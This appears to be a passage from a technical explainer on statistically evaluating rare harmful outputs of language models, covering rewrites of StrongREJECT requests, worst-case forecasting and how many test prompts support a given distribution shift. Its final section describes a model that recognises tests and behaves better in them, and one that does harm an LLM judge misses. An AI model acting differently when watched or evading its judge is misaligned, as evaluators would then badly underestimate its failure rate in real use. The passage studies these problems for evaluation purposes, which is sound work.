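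Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with the worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers. It can't confirm the tiny estimates, which may be too low because the unsafe model missed the most likely harmful answers.

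Estimates for individual questions can be used to forecast the worst case among new ones. If a share F of questions have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. When one question in a thousand exceeds τ, the chance is 63% after 1,000 questions. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question had rewrites on both sides. Their result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar questions, but provides little evidence that forecasts would be accurate for new topics.

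Forecasting further ahead requires extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that scores each test question by how likely it is to produce the behaviour. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst of, say, a million questions. The forecast depends on ten questions, so it varies with the evaluation set drawn, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that users will ask the kinds of questions that were in the evaluation.

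### What current test sets can support

The KL rule in the planning table can also be used to find the largest KL radius that a given number of test prompts can support. A set of n prompts has a 95% chance of including an event of probability 3/n, so its largest supported radius is about ln(n/3). The table applies this to the prompt sets in the study by Angell and colleagues. StrongREJECT is a public benchmark of harmful requests.

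| Prompts | Number | Rarest event with a 95% chance of appearing | Largest KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite flattery or invented facts (each set) | 20 | 14% | 2.0 nats |
| StrongREJECT requests | 313 | 1% | 4.7 nats |
| Rewrites of StrongREJECT requests | 7,725 | 0.04% | 7.9 nats |

For a shift in topic, the radius in the last row is too large. It should be 4.6 nats, because the rewrites come from only 309 different requests.

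These radii mean only that the test set would probably include at least one relevant prompt. If a model passed all 313 StrongREJECT requests, its failure rate on such requests could still be just under 1%, and its worst-case loss at a radius of 1 could be about 35%.

The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample from some source. People wrote or selected these prompts to be difficult, so the source is not the population of real users, and a ball around the source may not include that population. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users and estimating failure rates under that model.

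More responses to the same prompts don't increase the radius, although they can reveal a lot about those prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of the 313 requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who wants the average failure rate doesn't need either percentage, because one random answer to each prompt gives an unbiased estimate of it. For a fixed number of answers, it's best to spread them over as many prompts as possible.

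### Tests that the model recognises

Every rule in this section assumes that the model responds to a test input as it would to the same input in use. A model that detects tests and behaves better in them breaks this assumption, and collecting more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in use and on tests it doesn't recognise, but only 0.2% of the time on the 90% of tests it does recognise. The measured failure rate is 0.68%. With a million tests, the standard error is 0.008 percentage points, so the evaluator would be very confident in an estimate that is about a seventh of the failure rate in use.

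This is one of two familiar problems, depending on what reveals the test. If the clue is in the recorded input, such as an implausible company name, inputs without the clue are missing or rare in the source, so coverage is poor. If the clue is outside the record, perhaps in how the test software responds, the loss for a given recorded input differs between the source and the target.

If an evaluator could tell which tests the model had recognised as tests, they could treat recognition as one more attribute. Unrecognised cases make up 10% of the source and, if the model never classifies real use as a test, all of the target. Each unrecognised test would then get a weight of 10, and a million tests would have an effective sample size of 100,000. If the model recognised every test, no weights would work, and the evaluator would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or outcomes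 from real use itself.

Better sampling of responses doesn't solve this either. The methods for rare failures estimate how often the model fails on a given prompt, so any clue in that prompt can still affect the estimate. They also need a way to decide which responses are failures. Angell and colleagues use another language model as the judge, and note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge doesn't detect.
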